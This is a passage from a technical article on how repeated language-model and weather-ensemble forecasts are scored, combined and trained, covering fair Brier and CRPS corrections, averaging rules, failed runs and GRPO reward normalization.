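Ferro asks whether a different correction could be fair for dependent members and finds that the answer depends on the kind of dependence. If the correlation is the same for every yes rate, a fair score exists. It subtracts

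[1 + kρ/(1 − ρ)] × p̄(1 − p̄)/(k − 1),

which for five votes and ρ = 0.5 is six times the usual correction, enough to make some scores negative. But for two votes that are both yes with probability θ^c, where c is any constant above 1 other than 2 (the value for independent votes), the only fair scores are trivial ones that ignore the votes altogether.

Even where a fair score exists, the evaluator has to know ρ in advance, because estimating it from the ensemble under evaluation makes the score unfair again. Forecasters rarely state how their ensemble members depend on one another, so Ferro recommends scoring the ensemble under one or more plausible interpretations, including independence.

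Dependence that the forecasting system itself creates can do more damage. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* tested a neural network that adjusts each member of a temperature ensemble using all the others. Training on the fair score with nine members produced forecasts whose spread was about 20% larger than their typical error, although the two should match. With three members, the spread was 2.8 times the typical error, yet the fair score was even better. When evaluated on nine members, the network appeared to improve forecasts of temperature anomalies two to six weeks ahead, but on 100 members the same network appeared to make them worse. A second network, which adjusted each member without using the others, gave very similar results with nine members and with 100.

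Language models can produce the same effect if one prompt asks for several different answers, or if later runs can read earlier ones. In the extreme case, a model that always gives one yes and one no has a corrected score of exactly 0 on every question, because one of the two votes is always right. It would look like a perfect forecaster while conveying no information. The raw score of its average, 0.25, reflects its performance more accurately. An evaluator who finds a large gap between the two scores should check that the runs were separate.

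### BrierLM: scoring text from two samples

The pairwise form also works when the outcome is one of thousands of possible words. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses it for a model that predicts a vector standing for several tokens at once, which makes the model's probabilities too hard to compute.

For a forecast that gives probability P(x) to each possible text x, the paper defines the Brier score of the true text y as 2P(y) − ΣP(x)², where higher is better. Its estimate from two independent samples, x₁ and x₂, is

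1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂},

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because each of the first two terms has expected value P(y) and the last has expected value ΣP(x)². It is also 1 minus the pairwise product of errors, summed over all possible texts, so it is the corrected score for k = 2 on a reversed scale. The free first mistake reappears too: the estimate is 1 if either sample is right, 0 if both are wrong and differ, and −1 if both give the same wrong text.

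The paper applies this to runs of one, two, three and four tokens. Its BrierLM score is the geometric mean of the four scores, multiplied by 100. Because the geometric mean is nonlinear, BrierLM is biased even though the four scores are not, but the bias is small over a long text.

BrierLM was validated by training conventional language models, for which the usual log score (cross-entropy) is also available, and computing both scores at many points during training. The correlation was −0.966, and the rank correlation was −0.991. The signs are negative because a lower log score is better. The models ranged from barely trained to fully trained, and almost any sensible measure would improve over that range. The result shows that BrierLM tracks large differences in quality, but it is weaker evidence that BrierLM would rank two similar models correctly.

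### Noise in the label and noise in the forecast

The outcome a forecast is scored against can also contain sampling error. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study capability calibration, their term for how well a model's confidence on a question matches its success rate. The success rate is the share of its answers that would be correct if the model answered the question endlessly. Since they can't observe this directly, they estimate it by sampling 100 answers per question and taking the share that are correct.

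Let c be the stated confidence, a the true success rate and â the share of n answers that are correct. The expected value of (c − â)² is (c − a)² + a(1 − a)/n, so the measured score is again too high. Yang and colleagues remove the excess by subtracting â(1 − â)/(n − 1), the same correction as for k votes.

Here, however, the correction can't change how the methods of estimating confidence rank. It depends only on the labels, which are the same for every method, so it lowers all their scores by the same amount. With 100 answers, that amount is at most about 0.0025, which is not always negligible, since the best scores in the study are between 0.01 and 0.02.

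When the forecasts are noisy, each model has its own σ² and perhaps its own k. The raw difference between two models' scores then includes the difference between their penalties, and correcting for the penalties can reverse the models' ranking. A single study can have noise in both the forecasts and the labels. One method that Yang and colleagues examine samples several responses and uses the share that agree with the most common answer as its confidence. This share has its own sampling error, which the label correction does not remove.

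Reversals seem to be uncommon when the sample counts are similar. Ferro reports that for two seasonal rainfall forecasts, from ECMWF and Météo-France, the correction typically lowered the Brier scores by about 5% and usually left their order unchanged. Where the order changed, the difference between the scores was small compared with its standard error.

### Does the correction add noise?

An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one if it varies too much. For independent samples and a fixed outcome, the variance of the corrected score on one question is

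4(μ − y)²σ²/k + 2σ⁴/(k(k − 1)).

The variance of the raw score also includes the first term, at least when the samples are spread symmetrically around μ, and this term is usually much larger than the second. With five samples from the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9, the standard deviation of the score is 0.055 if the event happens and 0.126 if it doesn't, with or without the correction.

The correction increases the standard deviation of the score most when the forecasts are votes and k is 2, the smallest possible value. With two votes and θ = π = 0.7, the corrected score of a question is always 0 or 1. Its standard deviation, including variation in the outcome, is 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the raw score. On a benchmark of 500 such questions, the correction raises the standard error of the mean from about 0.017 to 0.018 and removes a penalty of 0.105. With five votes per question, both standard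 deviations are about 0.27.

For ensembles turned into normal distributions, Siegert and colleagues show that the corrected log score varies less, to a first approximation, than the uncorrected score. Their correction shrinks the squared-error term, while the Brier correction subtracts a second noisy quantity.

Adding questions reduces the random error but not the penalty, so correcting for the penalty matters more when there are more questions. On 20 questions, the standard error for the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9 is about 0.045, so correcting a penalty of 0.008 makes no practical difference. The penalty is larger than the standard error once there are several thousand questions.

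### Users receive k samples

The main objection to corrected scores is that nobody receives the limit forecast. *WeatherNext 3* keeps the raw score partly for this reason. *GenCast* (2023), a report on an earlier machine-learning weather model, describes a related problem. The model's ensembles start from a finite set of existing estimates of the current weather. Extra members would have to reuse those estimates, and a correction that assumes independent members doesn't account for the reuse. A similar problem arises when a language model draws more and more samples from the same few web searches.

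The objection is sound when every forecast in the comparison uses the same number of samples as the finished product, because the raw score then describes what users get. When the counts differ, the same reasoning supports adjusting the scores to the users' K. If a service averages ten runs and the evaluator can run only three, subtracting (1/3 − 1/10)s² from the three-run score estimates the score of the forecasts users will receive. *WeatherNext 3* uses the raw score except for baseline forecasts whose full ensemble was unavailable.

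Developers often need the other target. Leutbecher describes a study in which users of ECMWF forecasts could benefit from more than the operational 50 members, while scientists testing changes to the model could work faster with fewer than ten, provided they used fair scores. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair Brier scores to make ensembles of different sizes comparable. With large ensembles, the choice between fair and uncorrected scores hardly matters. In *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which has 51 members, using the uncorrected score instead changes the headline improvement over each rival by at most 0.56 percentage points. Language model evaluations, with perhaps three to ten samples, are much further from the large-sample limit.

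Adjusting to a finite K restores the penalty θ(1 − θ)/K for votes, and with it some reward for sharpening. Ferro advises using a fair score if people will treat the members as a random sample, and a proper score of the vote share if they will treat that share as a probability. Ferro thinks the second use is usually inappropriate for weather ensembles, but a service that publishes the average of ten model runs as its forecast is treating that average as a probability. Such a service could reasonably choose its prompts by fair score, to avoid rewarding distorted yes rates, and still publish the estimated score at K = 10.

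Even specialists sometimes leave the correction out. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), including Ferro and Siegert, cite fair scores as the remedy for small-ensemble bias but say they don't adjust for ensemble size. They compare a Met Office ensemble of 18 members with a machine-learning ensemble of 50. If both were reliable, with independent members, the smaller one would score about 3.5% worse because of its size alone. The Met Office ensemble had better temperature forecasts at every lead time except five days, and a correction would increase that advantage. The machine-learning ensemble did better at five days, but this could be partly due to its 32 extra members.

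## Ways of combining samples and what they gain

The penalty σ²/k and its correction apply to the plain mean of the samples. Evaluators also take medians, average on other scales, rescale forecasts to fit past results, or ask another language model to reconcile the runs. These methods can produce forecasts that differ by more than ten percentage points, even when they use the same five runs.

### Six rules applied to five forecasts

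Suppose five runs give 0.30, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.72.

The median is the middle value, 0.80. The trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85)/3 = 0.78. Both rules limit the influence of the run at 0.30. This helps if that forecast resulted from an error, but not if it reflected something missing from the other runs, in which case the combined forecast gets worse, as with the sceptical run on the WorldAtlas question.

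The fourth rule averages log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at one half, 2.94 at 0.95 and −2.94 at 0.05. The rule takes the mean

L̄ = (1/k) Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i))

and converts it back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L̄)). Here the five log-odds are −0.85, 0.85, 1.39, 1.73 and 2.94, so L̄ is 1.21 and the forecast is 0.77. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that this equals the geometric mean of the probabilities for yes, divided by the sum of that and the geometric mean of the probabilities for no.

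On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.8, so confident runs count for more than they do in an ordinary mean. If all the runs are on the same side of 0.5, the log-odds mean is at least as far from 0.5 as the ordinary mean. But a single run at exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and determines the result regardless of the other runs. Murphy's agent avoids this by clipping submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98.

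The fifth rule shrinks the forecast more when the runs disagree. Murphy treats the log-odds from each run as a noisy measurement of an underlying value, and pulls their mean towards a starting estimate L₀, such as the log-odds of a market price or a base rate:

aL̄ + (1 − a)L₀, where a = kτ²/(kτ² + v).

Here v is the sample variance of the runs' log-odds, and τ² is the variance of the underlying values around the starting estimate. The factor a is the earlier shrinkage factor on a different scale, except that v now comes from each question's own runs, so shrinkage is greater when the runs disagree more. In the example, v is 1.92, so with τ² = 1 and a starting estimate of 50%, a is 0.72 and the forecast is 0.71. Murphy also tried a simpler version, in which a falls linearly as the standard deviation of the log-odds rises, down to a fixed floor.

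The last rule, Platt scaling, rescales a forecast produced by another rule. It multiplies the log-odds by a slope A and adds a constant B, both usually chosen to give the best log score on past questions. A slope above 1 sharpens the forecast. With A = √3 and B = 0, the mean of 0.72 becomes 0.84.

| Rule | All five runs | Without the run at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.83 |
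| Trimmed mean | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Shrinkage by disagreement | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Mean, then Platt scaling with A = √3 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

If the event happens, the Brier score for all five runs ranges from 0.027 with Platt scaling to 0.086 with shrinkage. If it doesn't happen, the order reverses, and the score ranges from 0.50 with shrinkage to 0.70 with Platt scaling.

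### Measuring rules that the correction doesn't cover

The s²/k correction relies on the mean having expected value μ and variance σ²/k. The other rules generally have neither property. For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, the log-odds mean approaches 0.75 as the number of samples grows, whereas μ is 0.70.

The median does worse than the mean on this model. The median of an odd number of samples is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, so if π is 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.25 however many samples the evaluator draws. The mean of five samples has an expected score of 0.218. For yes-or-no votes, the median is the majority answer. With θ = π = 0.7 and five votes, its expected score is 0.365, compared with 0.252 for the vote share. The median suits cases where most runs agree closely and a few are far off. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the median of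 five has a variance of 0.29σ², compared with 0.20σ² for the mean.

The correction extends easily to shrinking the mean towards a fixed value by a fixed factor b. This is the same as shrinking every sample and then averaging, so the correction becomes b²s²/k. It doesn't extend to Platt scaling, which is nonlinear in the probability.

For the other rules, an evaluator can still use the earlier procedure of scoring smaller groups of samples and averaging the results. If there are too many groups to score them all, the evaluator can score a random selection of them.

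The five forecasts above contain ten subsets of three. The median is 0.70 in three of these subsets, 0.80 in four and 0.85 in three. If the event happens, the subset medians have an average score of 0.050, while the median of all five forecasts has a score of 0.040.

*AIA Forecaster* used a version of this procedure to plot score against number of runs, with 50 forecasts on each of 1,610 prediction-market questions. It describes the procedure as bootstrap resampling, which normally means drawing with replacement, so the same forecast can appear twice in a subset. Drawing with replacement adds (σ²/k)(1 − 1/j) to the expected score of the mean of j draws. The addition is negligible with 50 forecasts to draw from, but with five forecasts and j = 5 it is 0.16σ², nearly as large as the true penalty of 0.20σ². Small pools should therefore be sampled without replacement. Neither method can give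 the score for more than k samples.

Rules with fitted constants must also have those constants fitted on other questions. Murphy tested Platt scaling by rescaling each forecast with constants fitted to all the others. Some of the others concerned the same question with a different resolution date, so Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic.

### Pooled scores and combined forecasts

Five samples per question can also improve an evaluation without improving any forecast. The appendix of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* shows the difference for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and five versions of it, each trained with a different scoring rule as the reward. All six models forecast the same 965 questions five times, and the table gives their Brier scores.

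| Model | One sample | Five pooled | Median of five | Pooled minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1867 | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 0.0073 |
| Trained on log score | 0.1665 | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 0.0026 |
| Trained on Brier score | 0.1655 | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 0.0038 |
| Trained on spherical score | 0.1654 | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 0.0032 |
| Trained on Beta(2,8) score | 0.1653 | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 0.0032 |
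| Trained on Beta(8,8) score | 0.1732 | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 0.0030 |

Pooling scores each of the 4,825 forecasts separately, so its result, like the one-sample figure, reflects the performance of single runs and includes the full run-to-run variance. Taking the median combines the runs into a new forecast, which cancels some of their errors before they are squared in the score.

Chance alone moved the one-sample scores by up to 0.0026, enough to change the ranking. With one sample per question, the version trained on the Beta(2,8) score ranked first and the Brier-trained version third. With five samples pooled, the Brier-trained version ranked first and the log-trained version second. The pooled score is therefore the better baseline for judging the median. Compared with the single sample, the median appears to improve the spherical-trained version by only 0.0006, because that sample happened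 to score well.

The untrained model gained the most from taking the median of five runs, which narrowed its deficit to the Brier-trained version from 0.0213 on pooled single runs to 0.0178. The benefit of training is therefore about a sixth smaller with medians than with single runs.

Taking the median mainly improved how well the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. The paper measures this with the AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. The median had a higher AUC than single samples for all six models, for example 0.771 compared with 0.756 for the Brier-trained version. Calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and event frequencies, fell for two models and rose for four. The increases fit the earlier finding that averaging calibrated forecasts tends to make them underconfident.

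### Five runs of an agent with a structured belief

At every step, Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, rewrites a structured belief containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. Murphy ran the agent five times on each of 400 question-date instances from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. The instances cover 355 distinct questions, since some recur on a second date. They have 791 outcomes, since the data questions resolve on several dates.

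Murphy reports the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the mean Brier score. Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. Murphy plotted the index against the number of runs by scoring subsets of the five runs. The agent saw neither market prices nor base rates in these runs.

The index rose as the mean included more runs. Averaging log-odds raised it slightly further, but not consistently. For the shrinkage rule, cross-validation (choosing the constants on all questions but one and testing them on the one left out) selected no shrinkage, which makes the rule identical to the log-odds mean. Noisy forecasts need less shrinking when the limit forecasts are already too close to one half.

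*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also found little benefit from shrinkage. James–Stein shrinkage, a standard way of pulling noisy estimates towards a common value, improved the GPT-5.1 agent's Brier score by 0.9%, while taking the mean of ten runs improved it by 6.6%.

Murphy also compared the agent with a version that had the same search tools but no structured belief, using the mean of five runs for each. On market questions, the structured belief raised the Brier Index from 78.9 to 84.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 79.1 to 83.1 with Gemini 3 Flash. The average standard deviation between runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation rose slightly and the index fell by 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

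Steadier runs account for only a small part of the improvement. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the change in the index corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. If the spread is similar on every question, the smaller penalty for five runs accounts for under 0.002 of this fall, by the earlier calculation. The penalty could explain the whole fall only if the average variance without the belief were more than ten times the square of the average standard deviation. The limit forecasts must therefore have improved too. Murphy suggests that the belief may help the agent write better search queries, but could not test this separately.

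The choice of averaging rule matters less when the runs vary little. Around a forecast of 0.8, the mean and the log-odds mean differ by about 0.017 if the standard deviation across runs is 0.094, and by only 0.002 if it is 0.030.

### Runs that fail

Some runs produce no forecast because the agent times out, refuses, or ends without a readable number. Murphy's system records such a run as 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and the fifth fails, the mean drops to 0.86 and the log-odds mean to 0.91, while the median stays at 0.95. Murphy gives the smaller drop in the log-odds mean as a practical reason for averaging log-odds instead of probabilities.

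Recording failed runs as 0.5 pulls the mean toward one half, however many runs are drawn. If a share φ of runs fails and the successful runs have mean forecast μ, the overall mean approaches (1 − φ)μ + 0.5φ. The corrected Brier score then estimates the score of this distorted limit, because it counts every recorded 0.5 as a real forecast.

Counting failed runs as forecasts of 0.5 hardly matters when failures are rare. Across twelve configurations of Murphy's agent, only 147 of 24,000 runs (0.6%) failed. But in earlier experiments with Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of its market runs without a structured belief, compared with 82.4% with one. Since failed runs without the belief received 0.5, an agent that gave 0.95 whenever it finished would average 0.53 at the lower rate. Failed runs with the belief kept their latest intermediate forecast instead. Murphy left out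 these results because they mixed forecast quality with the ability to recover from failure.

The alternative is to average only the runs that finished, as Douven did for the simple rules in a study of 15 language models. Many of the failures in that study were formatting problems. Gemini Flash at first gave no readable probability for 88% of the statements, but one follow-up message asking for the required format recovered most of them. In the end, only 12 of the 3,120 answers in the main dataset were missing.

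Dropping failed runs is safe if failure is unrelated to what the run would have forecast. But if, for instance, runs that find conflicting evidence are more likely to run out of time, the remaining runs agree too closely and s² is too small. Dropping whole questions raises a similar concern. Murphy compared two ways of managing the agent's memory on 100 questions and kept the 92 on which every run had finished. One version had submitted a forecast in 191 of 200 runs and the other in 199, so the comparison excludes questions on which the first version tended to fail.

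An evaluator who drops failed runs should set k in the correction to the number of runs that finished for each question. A question with only one finished run has no variance estimate. If users will also encounter failures, the evaluator needs to score whatever the deployed service gives them, including any default forecast of 0.5.

### Supervising models and sharpening

A language model acting as a supervisor can read the reasoning behind each forecast, which no formula can do. *AIA Forecaster* tested three such supervisors on one ForecastBench question set, giving each ten forecasts per question. The first selected one of the ten. The second read them all and wrote its own forecast. The third looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them, and gave an updated forecast with a confidence level. The system used that update only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the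 mean.

| Procedure | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor selects one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes a forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches and may replace the mean | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Log-odds mean of ten, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |

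The mean, median and trimmed mean scored almost the same. The two supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the mean, which the report attributes to their giving too much weight to outlying forecasts. The supervisor that could search beat the mean by only 0.0015. Elsewhere in the report, choosing single forecasts at random a second time changed their score by more than that, from 0.1182 to 0.1199.

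Sharpening gained 0.0064, more than averaging had, and most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The factor of √3 comes from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden and did not need fitting. The complete system, which uses the searching supervisor as well as sharpening, also scored 0.1076 on this question set, so the supervisor had no further measured benefit once the forecasts had been sharpened.

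A slope fitted on the same question set scored 0.1071, slightly better than the slope of √3, but one fitted on an older benchmark did worse than √3, scoring 0.1104. Sharpening also improved the median forecast of human superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best slope was 1.72 for their median and 2.27 for the system. This suggests that the underconfidence comes partly from combining forecasts, not only from language models.

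Later results are less favourable to both methods. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a supervisor modelled on the one in *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the mean. The supervisor could search and received the reasoning from all the runs, but not their probabilities. Murphy doesn't mention a rule that falls back on the mean when confidence is low, which may matter because that rule limits the damage a poor supervisor can do.

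Murphy found no clear overall gain from sharpening Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts with Platt scaling, although the method had raised Kimi K2.5's Brier Index by 0.7 to 1.5 points. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Platt scaling made the GPT-5.1 agent's Brier score 1.7% worse. That comparison scaled single forecasts, which contain more random error than averages and so need less sharpening. Even so, the best slope varies between models, and a slope that helped a model in 2025 may harm its successor.

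The same paper reports the best result for a supervising model. The researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model to read the agent's forecasts and reasoning on a group of logically related questions and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for the mean of ten runs. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. A model without this fine-tuning made the score 4.0% worse. So far, the untrained supervisors that have beaten the mean add new evidence and step in only when they are confident.

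### Combining different models

Averaging repeated runs of one model can't remove the error in its limit forecast, but a second model may err in the other direction. If π is 0.7 and two models have limit forecasts of 0.60 and 0.75, their average of 0.675 is closer to π than either forecast. If the limit forecasts are 0.60 and 0.65, their average of 0.625 is closer to π than the first forecast but farther than the second.

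Averaging forecasts from different models helps less when their errors are more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of equally accurate models would remove at most 23% of the error variance. However, part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecast has a large error when something unlikely happens.

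Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five samples among five models on 113 tournament questions. The best mix took two samples from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a rescaled log score where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts resembled the other models' less.

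The study doesn't fully test diversity against repetition. It capped each model at three of the five samples, so it never tested taking all five from one model. It also used the allocations as weights on each model's average over three runs. The winning mix therefore drew on twelve runs and a two-model mix on only six, which gives the more diverse mix a smaller finite-sample penalty. The researchers also chose the best of 101 allocations on the same questions they used to score it.

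An evaluator combining different models can also learn how much weight to give each one. Repeated runs of one model are interchangeable, so there is no reason to weight them differently. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, fitted a weight for each model on past ForecastBench questions. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, at least one weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. Adding more models did not consistently help. Douven found that learned weights for 15 models beat the mean, the median and the log-odds mean on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Logistic regression, which in effect gives each model one weight, did about as well as a neural network.

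## Training forecasters on groups of samples

The combining rules above apply to forecasts from an already trained model. Developers also draw several samples per question during training, and how they score those samples affects how much the trained model's forecasts vary.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, the model samples a group of G answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

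Suppose four samples give 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is minus the Brier score. If the event happens, the mean reward is −0.115 and the advantages are −0.135, −0.045, 0.075 and 0.105, so training favours the reasoning that led to 0.8 and 0.9. If it doesn't happen, the advantages are 0.265, 0.155, −0.125 and −0.295. Training therefore favours an extreme forecast on any single question, and its effects balance at the right probability only over many similar questions. A larger group doesn't average out the randomness of the outcome, because all the samples on a question share the same one.

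### Three rewards and what they teach

The usual reward scores each sample separately. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this with the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. (For questions where the model writes its own answer, the paper adds a reward for accuracy, because correctness hardly changes the Brier score of a low-confidence answer.) Like the loss in *ConfTuner*, the Brier reward penalizes the full run-to-run variance σ², whatever the group size G. A developer could instead score the mean of the group's forecasts, which reduces the penalty to σ²/G, or use the corrected Brier score, which removes it.

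The table shows what each reward favours with eight samples in two earlier examples. In one, the model votes yes or no on events with a 70% chance. In the other, its stated probabilities vary around the truth (τ² = 0.04, σ² = 0.0225), and it can shrink them towards the base rate by a factor b.

| Reward | Penalty for variance | Best yes rate | Best factor b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of each sample | σ² | 1.00 | 0.64 |
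| Brier score of the group's mean | σ²/8 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Corrected Brier score | none | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Scoring each sample separately trains the model to give forecasts that suit a user who runs it once, but not a service that averages many runs. Rewarding the group's mean forecast brings that mean close to the true probability with eight samples.

The corrected score trains the model toward the right limit forecast but does not reward consistency across runs. A model that outputs 0.7 every time has the same expected reward as one that outputs 1 on 70% of its runs and 0 on the rest. A developer whose users average K runs could avoid this by adjusting the score to K samples, as an evaluator would.

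When the group is scored as a whole, every sample gets the same reward, so subtracting the mean reward leaves each with an advantage of zero. One solution is to reward each sample with the group's score minus the score the group would get without it. The subtracted score doesn't depend on that sample, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update.

With the corrected Brier score, the part of the loss that involves sample i is proportional to (p_i − y)(m − y), where m is the mean of the other samples. Its expected value depends on p_i only through the term p_i(m − π), where π is the probability that y = 1. If the other samples average 0.65 and π is 0.7, a forecast of 1 gives sample i the highest expected reward. If they average exactly 0.7, every forecast gives the same expected reward. The reward therefore pushes the group's average toward π but barely constrains the individual samples.

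### Tests on language models

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a group-mean reward in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. They trained language models to predict numbers, such as a program's running time, using the continuous ranked probability score to score 12 samples as a group. For yes-or-no votes, this score equals the Brier score of the vote share, so their reward extends the group-mean reward to numbers.

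In their example, the true value is 5 and three samples predict 3, 4 and 8. The 8 has the largest squared error, but it is the only prediction above the true value, and removing it would worsen the group's score by 0.36, as much as removing the 4 would. Removing the 3 would worsen the score by only 0.11, because the 4 is also below the true value and is closer to it.

In a model with four billion parameters, replacing a squared-error reward for each sample with the group reward raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.60 to 0.66 for running time and from 0.92 to 0.96 for memory use. It also reduced the error in predicting three chemical properties. Each prediction was the mean of 32 samples, which favors a reward that tolerates variation among samples.

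In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) reward pairs of samples in question answering. The reward is higher when the other samples agree with a right answer or disagree with a wrong one. This cut a Llama model's average calibration error on four datasets from 0.173 to 0.108, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.186.

However, their pairwise reward isn't proper. It gives two different wrong answers as much as two matching right ones. The corrected Brier score for text, where higher is better, gives the wrong pair 0 and the right pair 1. Yu and colleagues show that when accuracy is low, the pairwise reward by itself favours scattered wrong answers, so they add a separate reward for being right.

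Nobody seems to have used either the Brier score of the group's mean or the corrected Brier score to train a language model to forecast events, but weather modellers have trained models on corrected scores since at least 2024.

### Weather models trained on two or four members

Early machine-learning weather models minimized the squared error of single forecasts. Their forecasts lost fine detail at longer lead times, because squared error penalizes a storm in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the model puts it and once where it is. Scoring a language model's samples separately discourages variation in the same way. This is a defect in a weather ensemble, because each member should be a possible course of the weather.

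*AIFS-CRPS* describes how ECMWF avoided this. Its model makes several forecasts from the same starting state, each with its own random noise, and training scores them as a group against what happened. To limit computation, the high-resolution version was trained with only two forecasts per group, while the low-resolution version used four.

With so few members, the correction matters a great deal. For members x_1 to x_M and an observation y, the ordinary continuous ranked probability score is

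(1/M) Σ|x_j − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|x_j − x_k|.

The fair version replaces 2M² with 2M(M − 1). With two members, the ordinary score gives half as much credit for spread as the fair one, so training on it would produce ensembles that are too narrow.

The formulas also show why the fully fair score leaves the last member unconstrained when all the others match the observation. If the last member is a distance d from the observation, the first term is d/M. The last member also differs by d from each of the M − 1 others, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 2(M − 1)d/(2M(M − 1)), which is also d/M. The two terms cancel for every d, so the score does not push the last member back toward the observation during training. *AIFS-CRPS* notes that such cases become more likely when training uses reduced numerical precision.

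The problem arises in more cases with two members. *DLESyM-Ocean* shows that if both are too high, the fair score equals the error of the member nearer the outcome, so training doesn't move the farther one.

*AIFS-CRPS* trains its model with an almost fair score, which weights the fair score by 0.95 and the ordinary one by 0.05. If one of four members is 10 degrees off and the other three are exactly right, the penalty is 0.05 × 10/16, or about 0.03. This is small, but enough for training to push the stray member toward the observed value. The resulting model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead.

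The method has spread to other models. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) states that the fair score makes it possible to train on as few as two members. *IRENE* (2026), which forecasts rainfall over Italy from radar, trains on ten members with the almost fair score. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes a fair or almost fair score as the objective of the whole family of weather models trained this way.

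Language models would be harder to train this way. A weather model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can adjust each ensemble member directly, whereas a language model picks separate tokens and learns only from rewards. The members of a weather ensemble also correspond to yes-or-no votes, where some variation is necessary. Variation in stated probabilities has no value in itself, so keeping a small part of the variance penalty would be useful for a different reason, which is to give the model some incentive to be steady.

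### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Event forecasters still learn from a separate score for each sample. The original GRPO turns these scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues showed that subtracting the mean is harmless but that dividing by the standard deviation can change the probability the model learns to report.

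The group's mean includes the sample's own reward, so in a group of G samples, each advantage equals 1 − 1/G times the gap between that reward and the mean of the other samples' rewards. The others' mean is independent of the sample, so on average it doesn't affect the update. Subtracting the group mean therefore only rescales the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which is 0.94 for a group of 16. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived this factor for yes-or-no outcomes and showed that dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to several outcomes.

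Let q(y) be the true probability of outcome y given what the model has read, and let d(y) be the standard deviation of the reward across samples when y is the outcome. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as training towards

q̃(y) = [q(y)/(d(y) + ε)] / Σ_z [q(z)/(d(z) + ε)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This target equals the true probability only if the rewards are equally spread out under every outcome.

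#### A forecast of 0.7

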